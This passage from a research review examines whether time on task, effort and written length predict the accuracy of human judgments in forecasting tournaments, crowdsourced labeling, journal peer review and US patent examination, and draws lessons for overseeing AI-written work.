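The under-five-minute group was again clearly worse on rank order, by 0.31, but there was no reliable difference among workers who took longer. Beyond five minutes, taking more time therefore seems to have brought workers' forecasts closer to the actual results without helping them rank the incentives. One possible reason is that many workers set all their forecasts too low. Correcting that mistake reduces absolute error but leaves the order unchanged.

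Academics who took longer made worse forecasts. Those who took more than 25 minutes missed by 24 points more than those who took five to ten minutes, and their rank-order correlation was 0.29 lower. Time was measured from opening the survey to submitting it, as in many annotation logs, and DellaVigna and Pope suspect that some of the slowest people had left the page open and come back to it.

The researchers also found no obvious difference in accuracy between forecasters who clicked for more information about the task and those who didn't. Forecasters could open one link to try the key-pressing task themselves and another to read the full instructions given to the workers who did it. Of the academics, 44% tried the task and 22% opened the instructions, while none of the online workers who made forecasts clicked either link.

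A single trial forecast predicted accuracy far better. The forecast was for one of the 15 groups, which earned 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters already knew the results for similar payments. Workers had averaged 1,521 points with no payment, 2,029 at 1 cent and 2,175 at 10 cents. Anyone who noticed that the scores were levelling off could place the 4-cent group between the last two, and it averaged 2,132. Among forecasters who were online workers, those who came 100 points closer on this group were 31 points closer on the other 14. The figure was 24 points for students and 9.5 for academics.

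An online worker who came 200 points closer on the trial forecast would therefore do about 63 points better on the rest, which is more than the gain from taking 15 to 25 minutes instead of five to ten. When the researchers controlled for trial accuracy and confidence, the advantage of taking longer fell by about half. Part of that advantage therefore reflected differences between people that the single trial question measured more directly.

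The trial forecast served as a known-answer item, and it didn't have to resemble the other items closely. For instance, accuracy on the charity groups also predicted accuracy elsewhere. DellaVigna and Pope used the trial forecast, time and confidence to pick the most promising 20% of online workers. That group's average forecast missed by 73 points, compared with 95 for the academics' average forecast.

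### The length of written reasons

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied over 55,000 forecasts that people in the IARPA tournament had explained in writing. They took the first explanation each person gave on a yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. They scored each forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts from other people, which allows for the difficulty of the question and the news available at the time.

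During the tournament, people rated the quality of some of the explanations. Like the readers of the padded peer reviews, they tended to rate longer text higher, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count. But the outcomes show that length was essentially unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy.

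Atanasov and Himmelstein list two earlier results in which forecasters who wrote longer explanations tended to make smaller errors, though the correlations were weak (−0.12 and −0.22). Those figures compare forecasters, whereas the newer finding concerns single forecasts, so the two may well be compatible. Averaging each person's errors over many questions removes much of the luck in individual outcomes, so almost any real signal looks stronger when comparing people.

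In the newer study, Karvetski and colleagues also had a language model score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases to estimate a probability or oversimplifying a complicated situation. They combined these into one score, weighting the patterns by how well they predicted accuracy. The combined score correlated more strongly with accuracy for forecasters (0.51) than for single forecasts (0.19). If the earlier correlations for length weakened in the same proportion, they would fall to between 0.04 and 0.08 for single forecasts, which is close to zero.

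The human ratings followed the same pattern. They barely predicted the accuracy of a single forecast, but across forecasters their correlation with accuracy rose to 0.40. An organiser could reasonably use such ratings to help decide whom to trust, but it would be much harder to defend using them to decide which of a person's judgments to keep.

What forecasters wrote predicted their accuracy better than how much they wrote. In the sample that had human ratings, the language model's score correlated at 0.23 with accuracy on single forecasts, three times the correlation for the human ratings. The score was more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for distinguishing good ones from the very best. In a separate set of forecasts, however, human ratings of how helpful explanations were predicted accuracy on single forecasts about as well as the model's score, and were worse only for comparing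 forecasters.

### Changing how hard forecasters work

All these links come from people who chose how hard to work, and people who choose to work hard differ in other ways. Mellers and colleagues point out that knowledgeable forecasters may enjoy the task more and so spend longer on it, or that people who get absorbed in the task may become more knowledgeable. A small result from their study supports the idea that time spent is partly a sign of the kind of person. Forecasters who spent longer on a visual pattern test before the tournament later made slightly better forecasts (a correlation of −0.12 with their Brier scores), though the extra time on the test couldn't itself have improved those forecasts.

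In experiments, the project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams of about 15. Team members deliberated longer and made better forecasts, but they also shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, so we can't tell how much the extra time would have helped by itself.

Training raises the same difficulty. The project gave a random half of its forecasters about an hour of instruction in estimating probabilities, which improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters updated about 15% more often, although the difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that more frequent updating accounted for 17% of the improvement in accuracy, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to 35%. Most of the benefit evidently came from something else, possibly the techniques the course taught, such as looking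 up how often similar events had happened and averaging several estimates.

DellaVigna and Pope came closer to changing effort alone. Most of their online workers had only a chance of a prize, with five to win up to $100 depending on their accuracy. They recruited another 258 workers and promised each up to $5, also depending on accuracy. A worker who missed by 100 points on every forecast would get $4.50, and one who missed by 300 would get 50 cents. The instructions also urged these workers to take their time and think hard.

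The better-paid workers were no more accurate. Their average error was 17 points larger, which could easily be chance, and the margin of error allows for an improvement of at most about 6 points. But the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning workers to payment schemes at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. We also can't tell from the errors alone whether the money didn't make people work harder, or they did work harder but forecast no better.

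## Does time on task track accuracy in crowdsourced labeling?

Labeling work on online marketplaces is closer to everyday oversight than forecasting is. Organisers split a large job into small, repetitive tasks, and many people complete them for a few cents per task. The marketplace reports how long each task took, but that figure can be badly wrong.

### Errors in recorded time

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk can accept several tasks at once and leave some open while finishing others, which inflates the reported times. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) measured this error in *Instrumenting the Crowd* by adding their own activity logging to three tasks.

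| Task | Average time spent working | Average error in the marketplace's time | Error as a share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking the nouns in a list of 40 words | 73 seconds | 21 seconds | 29% |
| Tagging four images | 152 seconds | 27 seconds | 18% |
| Reading a passage and answering nine questions | 363 seconds | 37 seconds | 10% |

The error was proportionally largest in the shortest task, and many labeling tasks are shorter still. In the noun task, a few workers accepted a list and left it untouched for a long time, so an organiser who has only the marketplace's figures would do better to use medians than means. The size of the error may also be related to quality. In the reading task, workers with a larger gap between the two clocks tended to make more mistakes, although that result could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

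### Task fingerprints

Rzeszotarski and Kittur could also use their own logs to see how people spent their time. A script on the task page recorded every click, keypress, scroll, mouse movement and change of window, to the millisecond. Their software merged a long stretch of scrolling into a single event, so that scrolling alone couldn't make someone look active, and it marked every 200 milliseconds of inactivity. From each log the researchers calculated summary measures, such as the number of clicks, the number of different characters typed and the delay before typing began, which together they called a task fingerprint.

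In the paper's illustration, two workers tag a picture. The diligent one pauses for 1.1 seconds before typing the first tag, scrolls back to the picture, pauses for another 1.8 seconds and types the second. The lazy one types "man" and "dog" without a break, then waits 5.3 seconds before submitting. The lazy worker pauses for longer in total, so time alone could rank the two incorrectly, whereas a fingerprint also records when each worker paused.

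The researchers trained statistical models to predict quality from the fingerprints, using submissions whose quality they had already measured, and tested the models on submissions held back from training. In the noun task, 21 people made 185 submissions. They classified 83% of the words correctly on average, only 10 points better than the 73% a blank form would have scored. The researchers set a pass mark of 80%, which 116 submissions reached, so guessing "pass" every time would be right 63% of the time. A model that used the number of clicks, the number of boxes ticked and the error in the marketplace's time predicted pass or fail correctly 83% of the time.

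Click counts are a slightly unfair predictor here, since ticking a noun requires a click and the count therefore partly reflects the answer itself. Without click counts, a model based on scrolling, mouse movement and the timing error was still right 78% of the time. Predicting the exact score was harder, with a correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual scores.

When Rzeszotarski and Kittur also gave the model the identity of the worker behind each submission, that correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.89. Each person's work was fairly consistent in quality, so an organiser learns far more from checking some of their labels than from tracking their clicks and pauses. Even 0.33 may overstate how well behaviour alone predicts quality. There were so few workers that the model had usually seen other work by the same person, and a distinctive pattern of clicks and pauses could have partly revealed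 who it was.

The image-tagging task had no right answers, so two raters scored the tags for quantity and for how well they described the picture. To get a wider range of quality, the researchers asked half the workers to act as clever cheats and do as little as they could get away with. Many of those workers still produced acceptable tags. The raters judged 17 of the 114 submissions to be clear cheating. A model using only total time and the number of different characters typed classified 93% of submissions correctly, compared with 85% for labeling every submission honest.

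Fingerprints also predicted the quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.59 across all the submissions and 0.46 among the 81 that were at least acceptable. Part of the correlation was built in, because the number of different characters typed and the number of boxes filled in describe the tags themselves, and one of the two rating scales rewarded quantity. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that fingerprints can rank people who did the work properly.

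The reading task is a better guide to work that requires thought. Of the 63 submissions with usable logs, only four failed an attention check. The average score was 5.3 out of 9, which left plenty of room for scores to vary. The model's predictions correlated with the scores at only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The model used time spent with the page in view, the timing error, clicks, scrolling, mouse movement, and the delay between keystrokes in the one written answer. Shorter delays went with higher scores, apparently because many successful workers had pasted their answer from the passage.

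Time and activity logs are much better for identifying people who barely did a task than for ranking those who did it. Someone who skips a task leaves obvious traces, such as a very short completion time and hardly any scrolling, but two people who read a passage can leave almost identical logs even if only one of them understood it.

The model trained on the reading task did better on the noun task, where its predictions correlated with scores at 0.49, than on the reading task itself. The same distinction may explain this odd result. More people did the minimum on the noun task, and doing the minimum probably looks much the same in any task.

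### Slow answers and hard documents

Search engine developers need many judgments about whether a document is relevant to a query. As in preference annotation, the evaluator reads some text and clicks one of two options. The idea that judging time might help find mistakes in this work goes back at least to Smucker and Jethani's *Time to Judge Relevance as an Indicator of Assessor Error* (2012).

The eight students in Wang's study of legal documents were slower and less accurate on the documents they each called difficult. But their average speed on whole sets of 100 documents had no reliable link with their average accuracy on those sets.

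Students also tended to be slow on different documents. Across the four topics, 42 documents took at least one student more than ten minutes, but few of them took several students that long. An organiser therefore can't assume from one very slow judgment that the document is hard for everyone.

Some errors did not show up in the judging times. The students worked at about the same speed on documents they marked relevant as on those they marked irrelevant, but they recognised only 65% of the relevant documents, compared with more than 80% of the irrelevant ones.

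In a much larger dataset, most people were slower when they were wrong. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, reanalysed CIFAR-10H, a collection of over 500,000 labels that 2,571 people gave to small pictures with no time limit. They compared each person's average time on correct and wrong answers. Wrong answers took longer for 2,425 people, and correct answers took longer for only 118. The most likely reason is that most pictures are easy to recognize quickly, and the mistakes come from blurry or ambiguous ones. For people who show this pattern, slow answers are more worth rechecking than quick ones.

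### Limiting the time

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella et al., 2016) found that workers on the marketplace CrowdFlower made better judgments overall with a time limit than when they could take as long as they liked. The study set the limit by making documents disappear after a fixed period, and it measured quality as agreement with editorial judgments. Quality was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

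Less time may help because a limit keeps people who are working at home from getting distracted. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier study of online searching in which shorter limits reduced distracted browsing without harming overall performance. If so, the limit worked by making people more attentive during the time they had, and a minimum time would not have this effect.

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, ran a similar experiment in a private room at the University of Waterloo, where distraction was less of a problem. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, each judged the relevance of 120 newspaper articles on six topics. Half the articles were relevant. Everyone worked under limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per article, with the order varied to balance out the effects of practice. The article disappeared when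 the time ran out, but people could still answer.

| Time limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

With more time, people accepted fewer irrelevant articles, and this fall (last column) was highly significant. They may also have rejected a few more relevant ones, but those differences were small enough to be chance, as were the differences in accuracy.

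Whether the extra time is worthwhile therefore depends on what share of the articles are relevant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are relevant. At the rates in the table, a worker with the 15-second limit would accept 270 irrelevant articles, and a worker with the 60-second limit would accept 207. The worker with more time would miss four more relevant articles, but their overall accuracy would be about 76% instead of 70%. They would take a little over two hours longer to label all 1,000 articles. If half the articles were relevant, the improvement in accuracy would nearly disappear.

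People also didn't use all the time they had. With a one-minute limit, they took 17 seconds on average and ran over on only 39 of 1,920 judgments. The 15-second limit cut people off more often (344 times), but on average they finished well before it. The limits seem to have worked largely by changing people's pace.

For half of the topics, Rahbariasl showed people only the paragraph that an algorithm had picked as the most relevant part of the article. They took 10.6 seconds per judgment instead of 14.9 and were at least as accurate (72% against 70%). They also accepted more of the relevant articles. Spending less time didn't reduce quality, because the time saved would have gone to reading text that didn't matter.

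Participants' ratings of difficulty were a less useful guide to accuracy than in Wang's study. A quarter of participants called the articles on radio waves and brain cancer difficult, and a quarter said the same of those on railway accidents, but participants got 66% right on the first topic and 83% on the second. Rahbariasl asked about difficulty once per topic, while Wang asked about every document, and a single rating for 20 articles can easily miss the few that were difficult.

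Lim and colleagues tested much shorter limits in their own experiment. They wanted to make flat pay fairer, since a fixed fee gives slow workers a lower hourly rate than fast ones. Thirty people recruited through Prolific, another online marketplace, studied photographs of ten dog breeds and passed a test with no time limit. They then labeled 250 new photographs, each of which disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group. They could take as long as they liked to answer.

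Average accuracy was 88% in the group that saw each photograph for 0.1 seconds, 98% in the one-second group and 96% in the 2.5-second group, counting two very similar terrier breeds as one. Each group had only ten people, so the small drop at 2.5 seconds may be due to chance. Lim and colleagues suspect boredom. People could not answer until the photograph had disappeared, and four people in the 2.5-second group complained about the wait.

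The first second mattered most for photographs in which the dog was small, where accuracy rose from 69% to 95% between the two shorter limits. The researchers also simulated a common safeguard: asking three people and keeping a label only if at least two agree. The labels kept this way were more than 99% correct in every group. But people who saw the pictures for a tenth of a second agreed on only 161 of the 250, compared with 212 for those who had a full second. Too little time therefore led to more disagreement, which an organiser can detect without knowing the right answers.

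### Thousands of tasks

Workers who do the same task for weeks usually get faster, and an organiser may worry that they have stopped trying. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for signs of this in about nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk. Workers wrote short descriptions of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether those answers were right. The researchers followed everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks, and they judged accuracy by majority vote.

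Accuracy hardly changed between the start and end of a person's work, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. The researchers recorded times only for the checking task, where people got faster with practice without becoming less accurate. Their average time fell by about a quarter, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4.

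One kind of declining effort did not lower accuracy. About 7% of the people writing descriptions, and 2% of those writing questions, came to rely on stock phrases that would fit almost any image. Their sentences were true, so they counted as correct, but they were much less useful as training data. Hata and colleagues found these workers by measuring how often they reused the same word pairs, which is an easy check to run on any task that involves writing.

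Accuracy may have stayed steady because workers aimed for whatever standard would get them paid. To test this, the researchers hired another 1,134 workers to check image descriptions and hid three known-answer items in each task. They randomly assigned workers to a strict standard (96% correct on recent known-answer items) or a lenient one (70%), and showed only some of them their scores. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no reliable difference. The strict standard did drive workers away, as 200 of the 267 who faced it and could see their scores stopped once they fell below it.

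That also suggests a limit to the main finding. People who were tired, bored or at risk of rejection could leave, so those who reached 100 tasks were the ones for whom the work was going well. An organisation with a small, fixed team can't count on the same result.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied a team of that kind. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, each labeled 3,565 tweets in the language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round, they worked through seven batches in about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last on a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With five labels, that means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets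 in the first batch and about 68% in the last.

The annotators' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. This speedup doesn't seem to explain their disagreement, because the largest changes in speed and agreement came at different times. Speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. The annotators also spent almost exactly as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

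Two other measures were more informative. As the work went on, two of the three annotators more often gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean that they were labeling without much thought. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. In the final batch, which ran into the end of the semester, the first and last labels were over 20 days apart on average.

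Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a similar state of mind and read borderline cases similarly. Standards do seem to drift. Rahbariasl's review of the field describes a 2011 study in which assessors judged duplicate documents more consistently when fewer other documents separated the duplicates. But three students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together, and although the software hid their labels from one another, it couldn't stop them from talking. The tweets they labeled at about the same time also came mostly from the early batches, when everyone was fresh.

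With only three annotators, the study can't show whether faster people are generally better or worse, and agreement isn't the same as accuracy. It still gives a reason for caution in interpreting a falling average time. The Setswana annotators and the Mechanical Turk workers both sped up, but agreement fell only among the Setswana annotators, and within that group speed didn't indicate which labels were doubtful.

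Checking a small sample of each person's early work is a more reliable guide to accuracy than time on task. Hata and colleagues took workers who had completed at least 200 question-writing tasks and predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work. Assuming that everyone was average gave a typical error of 6.9 percentage points, while using each person's accuracy on their first five tasks cut it to 3.4. Those five tasks contained about 70 question-answer pairs, and having three people check each pair takes roughly 15 minutes of work in total.

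## Do peer reviewers and patent examiners judge better with more time?

Journal reviewers and patent examiners do work that resembles expert review of a long AI-written report or program. They spend hours reading a technical document, look for faults and write down their reasons. Journal reviewers decide how long to take, so their records have the same problem as the forecasting and labeling data. The US patent office sets how much time its examiners get, and cuts it when they move up a pay grade. The patent evidence is therefore much better for isolating the effect of time on judgment.

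### Hours spent on a review

*The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews* (Evans, McNutt and Fletcher, 1993) studied 201 peer reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. An editor who didn't know the reviewers' identities graded each review from 1 to 5, and 43% of the reviewers earned a 4 or 5. Reviewers who spent more time wrote better reviews in a simple comparison, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other traits.

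Four traits still mattered: being under 40, working at a top institution, being well known to the editor who chose the reviewer, and not knowing who had written the paper. A reviewer with all four had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none.

This doesn't rule out a real benefit from spending longer. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers...* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) suggests that younger reviewers may do better partly because they have fewer other obligations and spend more time reviewing. If so, an analysis that adjusts for age also removes some of the effect of time. An editor who only wants to know whose reviews to trust can still use the unadjusted link between time and quality, but it may add little to what the editor already knows about the reviewers.

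In a larger 1998 study of reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, Black and colleagues reported that the rated quality of reviews rose with the time reviewers said they had spent, up to three hours but not beyond. However, Callaham and Tercier describe the same study as finding that time had no predictive value in a regression. Both could be true. A simple correlation can disappear after adjusting for other factors, as it did for Evans and colleagues, and a linear regression can miss a gain that stops after a few hours.

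Three hours is close to what reviewers normally spend. *Being critical and constructive*, a guide for librarians who review papers, cites an average of 2.7 hours at a public health journal. It also cites a study that linked spending four hours or more to better reviews, so exactly where the gain stops is uncertain. DellaVigna and Pope's forecasting study found a similar pattern among online workers over a shorter time, with no further advantage after 25 minutes.

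Reviewers' backgrounds also predict review quality poorly. Callaham and Tercier followed 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who wrote 2,856 reviews in four years. Editors rated every review from 1 to 5, and the researchers tried to predict the ratings from academic rank, training in statistics, grants, editorial posts and other experience. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, their model would pick the acceptable one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

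The journal stops using reviewers who regularly get low ratings, and only 189 of the 2,856 reviews were unsatisfactory. Quality is harder to predict in a group that editors have already screened, so background might matter more among new applicants. Callaham and Tercier advise journals to rate reviews routinely, because a journal can't tell in advance who will write good ones. Hata and colleagues' results with crowdworkers support this approach, since a small sample of early work predicted later accuracy well.

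Callaham and Tercier didn't measure how long reviewers spent on their reviews. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a letter responding to their study, Kulstad (2007) proposed asking reviewers whether they had spent more or less than four hours. He acknowledged that such reports would be partly subjective.

### What a quality rating measures

All these studies use an editor's rating as a proxy for accuracy. A reviewer can miss a fatal error and still get a high rating for a clear, polite and detailed report, especially if the editor missed the error too.

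Some researchers have measured reviewers' accuracy directly by sending them papers with deliberate errors, which work like known-answer items. Pannell Discussions' *388. Reviewing journal articles* quotes an account of one such test at the *BMJ*, in which editors put eight errors into a 600-word study and sent it to about 300 reviewers. The median reviewer found two, and 20% found none. To learn whether reviewers catch more errors when they read for longer, an editor would also need to record how long each reviewer took.

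Researchers can also use planted errors to check the ratings. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers had reported, so they capture part of what makes a review useful.

Ratings of review quality are also noisy. At the NeurIPS 2022 conference, Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews. When two people rated the same two reviews and each scored one higher than the other, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring.

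The researchers also split the variation in ratings into three parts: differences in quality that raters agree on, differences in how harsh raters are, and everything specific to one rater's view of one review. If the agreed differences in quality have a variance of 1, harshness adds about 0.45 for most kinds of rater and the third part adds 1.47. The agreed differences therefore make up only about a third of the variance in a single rating.

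With that much noise in the ratings, studies will understate any link between effort and quality. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.29 if each review had one rating, or about 0.39 if three people's ratings were averaged. Medical editors may be more consistent than conference volunteers, and Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study that found strong agreement among medical editors. But noisy ratings can easily produce a weak correlation between hours and ratings even when spending more time improves reviews.

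Authors are particularly poor judges of their own reviewers. Goldberg and colleagues paired reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had similar ratings from people other than the authors. The papers' authors rated the favourable reviews 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. An oversight pipeline would risk the same bias if it let programmers rate the people who approve or reject their code.

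### Length as a measure of quality

A review's length is easier to record than the time spent on it, and journals already have it for every review. *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* proposes word count as a possible simple, objective measure of review quality, partly because nobody has established the validity of the existing rating scales. A very short review may well indicate that the reviewer did little work, but it is harder to tell whether a 700-word review is better than a 300-word one.

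Ordinary records can't show whether more time improves judgment. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey at a 2012 computer vision conference, in which authors found longer reviews slightly more helpful. The longer reviews may have contained more useful advice, or their length alone may have impressed the authors.

Goldberg and colleagues' padding experiment separates these explanations because the added text nearly tripled the reviews' length but contained nothing useful. The evaluators knew the paper's general area and could consult the paper, but had not handled it during the conference. Each evaluator saw only one version of one review, and the researchers didn't reveal that they were studying length.

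The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of seven and the originals 3.73. If you took one rating of each version of the same review, the padded version would come out ahead 64% of the time, with ties decided by a coin flip. The scores also rose on all four specific criteria, each on a five-point scale:

| Criterion | Increase from padding |
|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
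| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 |
| Shows an understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

The effect is large compared with the real differences between reviews. By the researchers' estimate of how much shared quality varies, an extra 0.56 points would move an average review ahead of about three quarters of the others. More experience may not remove the bias. Meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewers of many papers, scored the padded versions 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers, but there were too few meta-reviewers to be confident that the two groups differ.

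The evaluators knew they were in a study and that their ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision. However, real decisions do depend on such ratings. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of 30 research funders in which over 60% routinely rated every review they received. Some funders discard reviews they consider poor.

Review length may still contain some information about quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite another study that found a correlation between the length of the reviews an accepted article received and its later citations. Raters' preference for long reviews can't explain that correlation, but important papers may give reviewers more to write about. For written forecasts, which can be checked against outcomes, length was essentially unrelated to accuracy on single questions.

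Experiments on the review process also give little reason to expect large gains from extra effort. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) brings together 52 published experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies. The changes tested often affected whether people took part, how much effort they made or how the process ran, but had little effect on their judgments of the work, which depended more on who did the reviewing.

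These experiments don't measure a paper's true quality, so we can't tell whether reviewers who changed their behavior became more accurate. Boudreau concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

### When the patent office cuts the hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention meets the legal requirements for a patent, including that it is new and not obvious. The examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents and other publications) and compares it with the claimed invention. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejecting it must grant the patent, which requires almost no written justification.

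Examiners who run short of time should therefore err mostly by granting patents that a longer search would have ruled out, whereas a careless labeler may err in either direction. A code reviewer who can approve with one click but has to explain every rejection will probably also err mostly by approving too much.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tested this prediction in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*. They analysed decisions that about 9,000 examiners made on nearly 1.2 million applications between 2002 and 2012. The patent office allots hours by technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10% to 15%. Examiners at the top grade in the main analysis get about half the time they got at the lowest grade.

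The table shows the hours for one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the grant rate is than at the lowest grade (GS-7). Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grants | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
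| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Granting more patents isn't necessarily a mistake, so Frakes and Wasserman also roughly measured how much examiners searched, using the share of the prior art listed in a patent that came from the examiner instead of the applicant. This share averaged 55%. It was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after adjusting for experience. The measure exists only for granted patents, and the mix of those patents also changes with promotion.

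The share of rejections based on obviousness also fell by about 5 percentage points between the lowest and highest grades. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, which takes longer than most other grounds for rejection.

Frakes and Wasserman had no list of correct decisions, so they compared US decisions with those of the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, both foreign offices allowed 44%. This share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted at GS-7, after controlling for experience and differences between examiners.

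A 7-point drop in the average can mean that the additional patents are very weak. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications, and 48% of those patents, or about 29, also succeed abroad. After several promotions, the examiner grants 70, and 41% of them, still about 29, succeed abroad. The ten extra patents have added almost no foreign successes. These numbers are invented, and most real applicants don't apply in all three places, but the changes are close to the estimates that allow for experience.

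### Why this evidence is closer to causal

In most records of time on task, people spend longer on harder items. The patent office instead sets the time allotment in advance, by technology and pay grade, so a difficult application doesn't get a larger one. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within each group of examiners, so senior examiners shouldn't receive a larger share of applications that deserve patents. Frakes and Wasserman checked two features of the applications that examiners can't influence. The share that had first gone to the European and Japanese offices didn't change meaningfully with grade, and the share from large organisations stayed almost flat from GS-11 upwards.

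The researchers also compared the same examiner at different grades, so the result can't come just from examiners who were always lenient reaching high grades.

Comparing different examiners at one moment can be misleading. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents. But they had no data on promotions, and Frakes and Wasserman attribute much of the pattern to shorter time allotments and to differences between people hired in different years, so it is weak evidence that experience makes examiners careless.

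An individual examiner's grant rate, however, jumps at promotion and eventually falls with experience in the new grade. After nine or more years at GS-14, it is over 5 percentage points lower than just after the promotion. One explanation is that examiners gradually learn to find good reasons for rejection in the time they have, until the next promotion cuts that time. The estimates for long stays at GS-12 and GS-13 come from the minority who waited years for promotion, so they may not apply to examiners who rose quickly.

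### What else changes with a promotion

Promotions also bring more pay and, near the top, less supervision. Pay is an unlikely explanation, because examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates tend to fall during that period. Supervision is harder to rule out, because the last two promotions in the table let examiners sign first some and then all of their decisions themselves.

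Before each of those two promotions, examiners go through a trial period in which the office checks more of their work. Patent Progress, an advocacy blog, reports that allowances per decision fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% during this period and rose again afterwards. If so, some of the jump at these promotions may come from the end of the extra checks rather than the cut in examination time.

Frakes and Wasserman point out that grants also rise after the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stay the same. Supervisors could still become less strict informally, but obviousness rejections fall more than other kinds, which fits a shortage of time better than a general loss of effort. Informal leniency would also explain the later fall in grants only if supervisors relaxed their checks at each promotion and then slowly tightened them again.

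Another possibility is that examiners get better at fixing flawed applications as they become more senior. In *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*, deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021) study examiner's amendments, in which the examiner rewords an application so that it can be granted. They argue that learning to do this explains most of the rise in first-round approvals with seniority, without a loss of quality. These amendments might also weaken the foreign comparison, because if an examiner narrows a US claim until it is valid, a European rejection of the original, broader claim isn't evidence that the US patent is bad.

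The time an examiner spends on an application can also differ from the hours allotted. Examiners have to meet a quota and can spend longer on one application if they save time on another. The study therefore estimates the effect of a smaller time budget, but it can't show whether the applications that got more attention received better decisions.

### Drug patents and two extra hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2023), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, addressed some of these doubts by comparing two kinds of drug patent. A primary patent covers the active ingredient, and a secondary patent covers something else about the drug, such as a slow-release version or a new way of taking it. Examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures, and the rules for judging a new compound are fairly clear. Secondary features require a wider search and more judgment, so cutting examiners' hours should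 harm decisions on secondary patents more.

The researchers compared patents that examiners granted in the year before a promotion with those from the year after. With each promotion, the share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points. The average share across the sample was 86%. For primary patents, the share fell by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison included only 162 primary patents, against 948 secondary ones, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. If promotion simply made examiners lazier, we would expect a clear decline for both types.

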